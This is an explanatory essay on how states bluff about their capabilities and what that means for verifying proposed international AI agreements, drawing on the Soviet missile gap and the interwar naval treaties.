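# Capability bluffing and the verification of international AI agreements

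## Why states misstate what they can do, and what an AI agreement would check

Capability bluffing means deliberately misleading rivals about what one can do. States have done it with missiles, warships and biological weapons. It matters for artificial intelligence because governments have started talking to each other about AI risks, and researchers have proposed agreements that would cap the computing power used for AI models, exchange test results or put new models on an official register. Each of these agreements would start from declarations, which are formal statements of what a party holds or does. Verification means checking a declaration, and how much checking it needs depends on what the party could gain from a false one.

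Most of the documented misstatements about AI have come from companies, not governments. They still matter for treaties because private firms train the leading models. A government would have to base much of its declaration on what those firms told it, and could repeat exaggerations they had made to investors.

### Three ways to mislead a rival

A state overstates when it claims a larger capability or stock than it has. It may do this to deter an attack, get a better deal in a negotiation, or gain prestige. Nikita Khrushchev had all three motives when he exaggerated Soviet missile capabilities in the late 1950s.

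Concealment means hiding a capability or stock, or declaring less than the state has. It preserves surprise and keeps an adversary from preparing a defence. It also lets a state exceed a treaty limit while everyone else observes it.

Under a policy of ambiguity, a state neither confirms nor denies that it has a capability, which leaves rivals unsure. Israel's policy on nuclear weapons is the best-known case. Ambiguity suits a state with two audiences that would react in opposite ways. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, published in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, presents a formal model of a country with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to strike first if the country is building up strength. A clear answer would provoke one of them. In the model, whether ambiguity is stable depends on how hawkish the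 adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

### Why a rival's word settles so little

The standard account of lying between states comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational leaders can fail to find it partly because they have private information about their own forces and willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it.

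A small model shows the mechanism. States A and B dispute something worth 1. Let p be A's chance of winning a war over it, and c the cost of that war to B in the same units. Fighting leaves B with 1 − p − c on average, so B will let A take anything up to p + c. With p at 0.5 and c at 0.1, A can take 0.6 without a fight. If A does not know c, it has to gamble. Say c is either 0.1 or 0.3, and war would cost A 0.1. Taking 0.6 is safe. Taking 0.8 succeeds against a B with high costs and starts a war with a B with low costs, and that war is worth only 0.4 to A. The bigger grab pays on average as soon as A thinks the high-cost B is the likelier one. (The numbers are only an illustration. Fearon proves the general point, that under broad conditions A's best choice carries some risk of war.)

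In Fearon's model, an announcement by B of how hard it will fight changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war if B loses nothing by making it. If A demanded less whenever B talked tough, every B would talk tough, including those that would never fight, and A would learn nothing. A signal is informative only if it has a downside that a weaker or less determined state might not accept. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would hurt the leader at home if they proved false. Reputation can also help make signals informative when the same states deal with each other repeatedly.

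Fearon illustrates this with the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not stand for Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". So the incentive to bluff also makes honest statements harder to believe. The evidence on hidden capabilities is thinner. Fearon points to the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain of victory while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. But Fearon concedes that nobody had yet worked out the theory for hidden capabilities.

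Even with better information, states may fail to reach a deal. Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which states agree on the facts but fear that one of them will break the bargain once it has grown stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment. If that is right, verification is most valuable when it gives early warning of a breach, though a treaty also needs accurate figures at signing.

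### A worked example

A claim of strength is less informative the more weak states would also make it. To illustrate Fearon's result, suppose 30 of 100 states are strong. All 30 claim to be strong, and so do half of the 70 weak ones. Of the 65 states making the claim, 30 are strong, so hearing it raises the probability that a state is strong from 30% to 46%. If all 70 weak states make the claim, the probability stays at 30%.

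Now replace the claim with a test that every strong state passes and only 5% of weak ones do. On average 3.5 weak states pass along with the 30 strong ones, and 30 out of 33.5 is about 90%. In general, if s is the share of strong states and f the share of weak states that manage to send the same signal, the probability of strength after seeing the signal is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × f).

A verification scheme against overstatement is an attempt to push f down.

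A strong state can conceal its capability by failing a test on purpose. If half of the strong states did so, an average of 81.5 states would fail, 15 of them strong. A failing state would then have an 18% chance of being strong, compared with zero when every state takes the test honestly. A test that is very good at exposing boasts can therefore be rather poor at exposing hidden strength. These percentages also assume that the observer knows the starting share of strong states and the pass rates, both of which would be guesses for national AI programmes.

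### When hiding pays, and when doubt protects

States reveal some of their secret military capabilities because hidden ones bring no political influence in peacetime. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019/20), explain that revealing a capability gains this influence but gives adversaries the chance to blunt an advantage the state could have kept for wartime. Most earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long think this is too strong for long peacetime rivalries. They expect more disclosure when the state might be able to duplicate the capability, so that exposing it does not use up the only one, and when the adversary may be unable to respond with countermeasures.

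Their historical evidence comes from American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War, one field in one rivalry, so it is a loose guide to AI. Holmes (2020), reviewing them in *Article Review 145*, points out that a state can reveal what a weapon does while concealing how it works, and this point may apply more readily to AI. For example, a state might disclose just enough about a long-range missile to convince others that it can hit ships at that distance, and keep the technical data secret. AI developers can do something similar by publishing a model's results while keeping its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training method secret. Holmes also repeats the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that a weapon's appearance can mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in full view on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The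 Soviet ships looked more formidable, although the American ones were better by the measures that matter in battle.

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008) found that doubt about whether a state has a weapon can substitute for having it. In their model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, which starts without advanced weapons. B first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to let in inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

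A's decision depends on three quantities. Attacking an unarmed B is worth a to A, and only A knows a. If B is armed, the value of attacking falls by c. Leaving an armed B alone carries an expected loss of d, because there is a small chance that B would share its weapons with terrorists. So A attacks an unarmed B if a is above zero, and an armed B only if a is above c − d. Doves, with a below zero, never attack; hawks, with a above c − d, always attack; and opportunists, with a in between, attack if they find out that B is unarmed.

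If A always learns whether B is armed, every opportunist attacks an unarmed B, which gives B a strong reason to arm. If A never learns, some opportunists hold back, and B gets some protection without buying weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt", a phrase others had used for Saddam Hussein's refusal to make clear that Iraq had no such weapons left. An armed B may also keep quiet, because A could take an open display of weapons as a sign that the regime is dangerous. When doubt makes B unlikely to arm, every type of A is better off not knowing. If A can choose between a tough message that triggers inspections and a conciliatory one that does not, the tough message always raises the risk that B will arm.

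This result holds only for some values in the model. If arming is so expensive that B would stay unarmed under full disclosure, A gains nothing from ambiguity, and the usual case for inspections stands. Ambiguity also leads some opportunists to attack a B that turns out to be armed. Still, the model gives a reason for caution about AI agreements, because disclosure that shows a country to be far behind could push it to catch up faster, particularly if the leader can exploit the gap.

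### What each kind of agreement would ask parties to declare

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the chips a party may run. Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. A party under a training cap would declare its large training runs and the FLOP used in each. Stocks of AI chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of one Nvidia H100. If the cap is on chips, the party would declare how many it has and where they are.

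In evaluation sharing, parties give each other the results of tests on what their models can do, or access to run such tests. The declaration here is a set of scores, which are of little use unless the party also states which model version was tested and under what conditions.

Under model registration, a party would have to enter AI models above some threshold in an official record, declaring that each model exists, who made it and which facts put it over the threshold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a version that starts before training. Developers would notify their government or an international body of a planned large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would verify the notification before granting access.

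Some of these declarations are easier to check than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify the amount, allocation and location of computing power now or soon. It also warns that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. That favours compute caps over evaluation sharing, at least for now, although a chip count is only a proxy for what the models can do, which is what most people worry about.

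A checker has to ask whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Correctness means that what the party declared is true. Completeness means that the party declared everything it should have. The pair of terms comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Overstatement threatens correctness: the list has 50,000 chips at a site and the building holds 30,000. Concealment mainly threatens completeness, because the undeclared data centre is not on the list at all. (It can damage correctness too, when a party lists a training run and understates its size.)

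To test whether a declaration is correct, inspectors check each item on the list. To test whether it is complete, they have to look for things nobody has told them about, in places they may have no right to enter. They can finish checking the list, but the search for undeclared items ends only when they decide they have searched enough. In the meantime, states often rely on national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Ambiguity complicates both tests. A duty to declare forces a state to give up its ambiguity or refuse, and a vague declaration leaves inspectors with nothing definite to test.

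### Inflated baselines

Whether a country cheats on an arms limit by declaring too little or too much depends on how the agreement sets the limit. Suppose the parties agree to cut their chips by 40% from whatever each of them declares at the start. A country that has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents could keep 600,000 if it declared accurately, and more if it overstated its stock.

| Opening declaration | Quota after a 40% cut | Real reduction |
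|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (true) | 600,000 | 40% |
| 1,250,000 | 750,000 | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| 1,670,000 | 1,002,000 | none |

If an agreement cuts declared chip stocks by a fraction r, a party can avoid any real reduction by declaring 1 ÷ (1 − r) times its true stock, or about 1.67 times for a 40% cut. A rival that had the same true stock of 1 million chips and declared it truthfully would be left with 600,000. The inflating party could even pretend to retire chips that never existed.

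If the agreement instead allows every party the same fixed number, say 600,000, a country with a million chips does best to declare 600,000 and hide the rest. The choice of formula therefore affects which lie inspectors will have to look for. Proportional cuts have an advantage because the lie is one of correctness, which a count of the chips at the declared sites should expose, provided the count happens before the quotas are set. A baseline built on past activity, such as the FLOP a party used last year, would be harder to audit because there may be nothing left to count. Even with an honest count, a party can legally inflate its baseline by buying more chips before the baseline date.

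### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

By then the United States and China were discussing AI at the highest level, but not any of these agreements. Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new AI dialogue, among other outcomes. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese government announced the dialogue as a formal result, while the American government at first issued no matching statement. An earlier attempt, a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

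On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on chips out of it. China accepted within the week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both the incident channel and the AI dialogue among the results of Xi's state visit, with the next exchange due in November. The list includes no provision for verification. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or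 what would follow an alert.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods without results is a weak form of evaluation sharing, because it gives neither side anything to falsify.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of his account, mentions no means of checking this. The promise would be hard to check, since an outsider cannot easily tell from a military operation whether a person approved it. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December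 at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain's proposal comes closer. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could become a form of verification, but in December the compact was still a plan to negotiate.

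People inside the industry have pressed for something stronger. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. It is hard to see how competitors could pace each other without verification, although the statement does not use the word.

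The most direct treatment is an academic paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other researchers. It examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and stresses that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. Someone would also have to do the checking, and the Asia Society found that neither government had an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body with the most experience of testing these models, works through voluntary arrangements with the companies.

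## The Soviet missile claims of 1957 to 1961

In January 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet Union had organised serial production of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. Between those dates, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead. Khrushchev's boasts only partly explain that belief, which lasted until the US could look for the missiles itself.

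### The bomber display of 1955

The Soviet Union had already overstated its strength in aircraft. At an air display in 1955, the same ten Bison heavy bombers appear to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of an air force's planes are always out of service, that implied a fleet of up to 40. American analysts overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the "bomber gap". The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total.

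The display may have raised American estimates higher than the Soviets wanted. When the American general Nathan Twining visited in 1956, his hosts put only seven heavy bombers in the air and took his party to an obsolescent engine plant. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, thinks they wanted to bring the inflated estimates down. He had little direct evidence of Soviet intentions and inferred them from public statements and deployments, so this reading is plausible but not established. It would make sense, though, because a rival who believes an overstatement may build more weapons in response.

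### What Khrushchev claimed

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test, and in October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, which made the later claims easier to believe.

*Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service, collects Khrushchev's public statements on ICBM production. In November 1957 he spoke only of "production". A year later he said production had been "successfully set up", and in January 1959 that "serial production" had been "organized". On 13 February he said the Soviet Union had "mastered" it. He added in the same speech that Western leaders had stopped doubting the claim because the Russians had made it.

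None of these statements contained a number. Even "serial" was vague. A visiting Soviet professor told the New York Times that it meant a stage between prototypes and mass production, while the official Soviet translators soon switched to "volume" production in English. Khrushchev was mixing overstatement with ambiguity, so listeners would imagine a large force but have no figure to disprove.

In November 1959 Khrushchev went further and boasted of having "stockpiled so many rockets" that the Soviet Union could wipe out all its probable opponents. The first Soviet ICBM did not go on combat duty until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles was not so important,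 as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power.

### What the Americans added

Some American analysts believed him. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, describes a June 1959 CIA paper that accepted as fact that mass production had begun. But the forecasts also drew on evidence. The US could monitor Soviet test flights, and its analysts assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy any missile they kept testing. They then projected numbers from factory capacity, using the output of one plant for the low figure and two plants for the high one.

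In August 1959, an expert panel noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since the panel's last meeting, fewer than the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. This ended talk of a crash effort, but the forecasts were still not close to the truth.

The table compares three national intelligence estimates, the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies, with the real force. The first two estimates and the actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter, and the third estimate from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

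| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force view, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Air Force view, June 1961 | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | no figure | 75–125 |
| Air Force view, September 1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
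| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The agencies' February 1960 forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The figures of 200 and 640 launchers were American, and Khrushchev had never claimed even the lower one.

The Air Force gave the highest long-range figures and stood to gain from them, since a large Soviet missile force was an argument for a large American one. The Army and Navy preferred lower numbers. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. That does not prove bad faith, and the Arms Control Association finds it hard to reach firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives.

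Politicians then picked the estimates that suited them. Officials had been telling Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, and these figures were easy to mistake for predictions. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, switched to how many they probably would build and said there was no gap. Senators led by Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis of the estimates had changed, and questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, harshly. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, preferred the Air Force's figures to what administration officials told him. In October he said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. The US never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the period of the alleged gap.

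### How satellites and a spy ended it

By February 1960 the US had not identified any operational launch sites. A working group then reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers, and they could find no sign of construction on that scale.

This should have counted heavily against the forecasts. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could argue that the missiles were in the rest of it. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the Air Force kept arguing this for as long as any territory remained unexamined. This is the completeness problem again, because the CIA could refute the claim only by showing that the missiles were nowhere in the country. The search became harder on 1 May 1960,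 when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites and the overflights stopped.

In August that year an American satellite in the Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from orbit. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A December flight photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and by the summer of 1961 analysts could identify launch complexes under construction. The complexes were hard to miss because they had railway spurs and paired launch pads and took at least 18 months to build.

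Besides the photographs, the US had evidence from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the US and Britain. He told them in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. American monitoring of the test range also showed that the Soviets were developing new ICBMs. This helped explain why they had deployed so few of the first type, the SS-6, which was bulky and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

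In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, although they judged that they had good coverage of only slightly more than half of the most likely deployment areas. They could do this because the photographs, test data and human source all pointed to a small force. The Air Force still dissented, partly because it believed that such an aggressive Soviet foreign policy had to have a substantial force behind it, which is the inference a bluffer wants a rival to make.

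### Open Skies and the meaning of a refusal

A state that has less than it claims will resist inspection because inspectors would discover the shortfall. A state with a hidden arsenal will resist it too. If both are equally likely to refuse, a refusal does not help other states tell whether a state is exaggerating its arsenal or hiding one.

The Soviet rejection of Open Skies is a good test of this argument. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the US and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. According to Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, Eisenhower's advisers meant the offer to test how serious the Soviets were about disarmament, and if the Soviets failed, the US could begin a large arms programme to preserve its lead. Bohlen, the US ambassador to Moscow, recorded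 the Soviet reaction that evening as "100 percent negative" (*Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, 1955). Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the plan would merely confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had.

Western leaders suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was hiding something very dangerous, but his son Sergei Khrushchev writes in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that the secret was that "they had nothing to hide". According to Sergei, his father feared that the West might be tempted into a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was.

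This is a son's recollection and it flatters his father, but other evidence fits it. The refusal came in the same year as the Bison display, which aerial photographs of Soviet airfields could have exposed. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*, Khrushchev recalled worrying that an enemy could easily spot the SS-6's launch pad from the air and destroy the missile before it took off. His worry concerns a slightly later period, but it shows that a weak state can have a sound military reason for secrecy as well as a wish to protect its boasts, because a few exposed missiles are safer if the enemy does not know where they are.

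There are other explanations, though. The Soviets objected mainly that Open Skies did not reduce any weapons, and also that it left out American bases in other countries. The US widened its offer in August to cover those bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), but the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, repeated the complaint in September. The article argued that the real reason was the unequal bargain. Anyone could hire a private plane and photograph almost all of the US, so the Soviets would have lost far more in secrecy than they gained in information. The article also suggested that they did not want the Americans to photograph their labour camps.

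The Soviet refusal was only partial. In November 1956 the government said it was prepared to consider aerial photography of a zone extending 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two blocs in Europe. In April 1957, as part of a plan that included force reductions, it proposed zones that would have opened about 7.1 million square kilometres of Soviet territory and a similar area of the US. A government that could not risk being observed at all is unlikely to have offered this, although zones would have let it keep its most sensitive sites out of view.

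Fear of exposing weakness was probably one of several motives, and the American test could not distinguish between them. An observer would learn more from seeing which of several kinds of inspection a state accepts than from a single yes or no. Offering a choice would also let a weak but honest state cooperate without showing a stronger rival where to strike.

### What the bluff cost

The Soviet Union gained little from its exaggerations. Khrushchev's first attempt to force a German peace treaty, by setting a six-month deadline, failed in 1959 when the NATO countries stayed united, even though he was in the middle of his campaign of missile claims. Once the Americans knew the truth, the Soviet claims became more modest. In January 1962 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, only quoted Kennedy as saying that the two sides were equal in strength.

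Mihalka attributes the Cuban missile crisis partly to this loss of face. In his view, Khrushchev had no satisfactory ICBM in production and tried to make up the deficit quickly by secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, while denying that he was doing so. A U-2 found them in October 1962, and the discovery publicly exposed the Soviet Union as the weaker side for a second time. The Soviet Union then began a huge armament programme of its own and had more than 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970.

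The US raced to close a missile gap that was in its own favour. It is hard to say how much of its build-up came from the Soviet bluff, because Eisenhower's advisers had been considering a big arms programme since 1955 and the first American ICBM was operational in September 1959. Still, the bluff strengthened the case for building more missiles sooner, and those missiles eventually left the Soviet Union further behind than it had been when Khrushchev started boasting.

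### The comparison with Chinese AI

Some analysts see a similar mistake in American warnings of an "AI gap" with China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in 2022, sets them beside the missile gap. It cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake and that a convincing pretence could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying something unachievable. (The article also repeats Daniel Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 intelligence estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The September estimate was 10–25, and the figure of four came from later analysis.)

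The comparison fits the American side better than the Soviet side. Companies and agencies that would benefit from a larger AI budget have a reason to favour high estimates of Chinese capabilities, much as the Air Force did with Soviet missiles. But Khrushchev was a head of government describing his own state's arsenal, whereas many claims about Chinese AI come from private companies describing their products.

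The remedy does not carry over well to AI either. Corona could correct the missile estimates because ICBMs needed launch pads, which analysts could count. Satellites can also help to find large data centres, but a photograph of a building does not show how capable the models trained inside it are. The Bulletin's case against an AI gap has the same weakness, because it relies on the lead that the US and its allies held in semiconductors, influential research and skilled people, which are inputs that a country can use well or badly.

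When a Chinese company releases a model, American researchers can run it and see what it does, whereas the CIA could not test an SS-6. They may therefore disprove an exaggerated claim about a released model within days. When a company or government keeps a model to itself, outsiders have only a claim, some indirect evidence and much that they cannot observe, which puts them closer to the position of the analysts in 1959.

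## False warship tonnages under the naval treaties, 1922 to 1939

Between the world wars, several governments accepted treaty limits on warship tonnage and then declared their ships to be lighter than they were. Khrushchev later did the opposite, exaggerating missiles that no treaty limited. The naval treaties resemble a compute cap more closely than most arms agreements do, because they set a numerical limit in an agreed unit and each party measured its own ships.

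### The limits and the unit

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers ("capital ships") at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, and most other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons.

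A ship's displacement is the weight of water its hull pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. This changes with the load, so the negotiators had to agree on which load to count. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in this condition. Leaving out fuel was a compromise that partly protected the Americans, who would otherwise have had to build weaker ships than the Italians within the same limit.

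Each party had to tell the others the displacement, length, beam and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water) of each new capital ship or carrier when building began and again on completion. Nobody had a right to check these figures.

The London treaty of 1930 kept the definition for surface ships and added limits on each country's total tonnage of cruisers and smaller vessels. Its 1936 successor, which Japan did not sign, dropped the national totals and limited only the size and guns of individual ships. The text, published by NavWeaps as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, required each party to give four months' notice before laying a keel, along with about a dozen details of the ship, but it again did not provide for inspection.

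Germany joined the system separately. In June 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep its navy to 35% of British tonnage, with a higher share for submarines. A second agreement in July 1937 included the 35,000-ton limit for a battleship and an exchange of building plans.

### Designing around the definition

Some designs took advantage of the treaties' wording without breaking it. The Washington Treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one did not count towards a country's carrier quota. By 1936 the definition covered carriers "whatever their displacement". The exemption for fuel lasted longer, and it let a navy give its ships a longer range without using up much of its permitted tonnage. The German battleship Bismarck had a standard displacement of about 41,700 tons and weighed 50,900 tons fully loaded, according to Weapons and Warfare, and the treaties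 ignored most of the 9,200-ton difference.

Japan originally designed its Mogami-class cruisers to fit the treaty limits. According to Navypedia, Japan could build another 50,955 tons of cruisers by the end of 1936, and the naval staff thought the best use of this allowance was four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, a total of 50,900 tons. The 1930 treaty classed cruisers as heavy if their guns were larger than 155 millimetres and light if they were not, and the Mogamis carried fifteen 155-millimetre guns. From 1939, when the treaties no longer bound Japan, the navy replaced these with ten 203-millimetre guns, which made the ships heavy cruisers.

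All of that was legal, but the Mogami's declared 8,500 tons was false. The two problems required different remedies. An inspector with full access to a 9,000-ton carrier would have found no violation, so the other parties could only have changed the definition. The definition was adequate for the Mogami, but someone needed to measure the ship.

### Ships that were heavier than declared

| Ship | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
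|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Mogami (Japan) | 8,500 | 11,169 | 31% |
| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |

The evidence is best for the German ships. Both of their figures come from a navy memo of 18 February 1938 that prosecutors used at Nuremberg, reproduced in Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). The actual weights of the other two ships are less certain and come from reference sites, World War II Database's *Mogami* and Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Other accounts put the Mogami nearer 11,000 tons, which would still be 29% over its declared tonnage.

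Japan's false figure for the tonnage of its Mogami-class cruisers allowed it to exceed its treaty total. At their real weight, four Mogamis used about 44,700 of the 50,955 tons Japan was allowed, which left too little for either of the two further ships it planned.

Germany's motive is harder to explain, because its ships fitted within its total tonnage allowance. At the weights in the memo, the two ships of the Scharnhorst class and the two of the Bismarck class came to 146,000 tons. Three older armoured ships, nominally 10,000 tons each, actually totalled about 34,000. Together that made about 180,000 tons, below the 183,750 that the defence at Nuremberg gave as Germany's allowance. The Scharnhorst was also well below the 35,000-ton limit for a single ship, so Germany could have declared her true tonnage.

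Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, admitted the violation at his trial. In Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946), he said that the navy had reported the original design figures, and that the ships then grew heavier as designers added internal walls to make them harder to sink. This may be part of the explanation, but the memo is evidence that it is not all of it. The memo also lists three lower figures, from 43,000 to 46,850 tons, that the navy might report for a planned class, "H", which would displace 56,200 tons. Nobody had started building these ships, so weight added during construction cannot explain the lower figures.

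The memo's writer advised, for political reasons, against notifying a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish soon, so that Germany would not "be held responsible for a race in armaments". When a British prosecutor asked Raeder why Germany had not told Britain that the existing ships had come out 20% heavier, he replied that he could not say. A government may therefore understate even a permitted capability to avoid alerting its rivals.

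### What the British knew

A navy that reported a false tonnage also had to report a false draught, even though the real draught was visible from outside the ship. The German navy reported a draught of 7.5 metres for the Scharnhorst, but the real figure was 8.55 metres. For a hull 226 metres long and 30 metres wide, an extra metre of draught means roughly 5,000 more tons. An observer on the quayside who knew how much fuel was on board could have estimated the ship's weight fairly well.

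In August 1936 aviation fuel exploded aboard the Italian cruiser Gorizia, and the ship put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs, which gave the British a close look at it. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, dockyard workers and naval staff could easily tell that the ship was far heavier than its publicly stated weight, and they reported this. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised the matter with the Italian government.

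Germany's figures for the Bismarck reached London in July 1936. According to an unsigned history in Weapons and Warfare, the director of naval construction concluded from the broad beam and shallow draught that Germany intended to use her against Russia in the Baltic. Raeder testified that German river mouths were too shallow for deep ships, and this innocent reason for such a hull probably made the false figures more believable. By early 1937, some officers in naval intelligence argued that the ship was bigger than declared. After her launch in 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg judged that she was "drawing a good deal more than she should".

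In public, ministers expressed confidence. On 26 April 1938, two months after the German memo, an MP asked Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, whether he was satisfied that Germany was carrying out the 1935 agreement, and he said yes (Hansard's *HC Deb 26 April 1938 vol 335 c23* (1938)). In May 1939 another minister assured the Commons that Britain had received particulars of all the latest German ships (Hansard's *HC Deb 10 May 1939 vol 347 cc482-3* (1939)). That may well have been accurate, but it confirmed only that Britain had received the declarations, not that they were true.

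### Why nobody made an accusation

The treaties offered little recourse against a party suspected of cheating. The 1936 treaty allowed a party to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built an oversized ship, but it had no procedure for suspected cheating by another party. Britain could keep quiet, or it could complain and risk losing the agreement. A complaint might also have forced Britain to reveal how it knew and to pay for bigger ships of its own.

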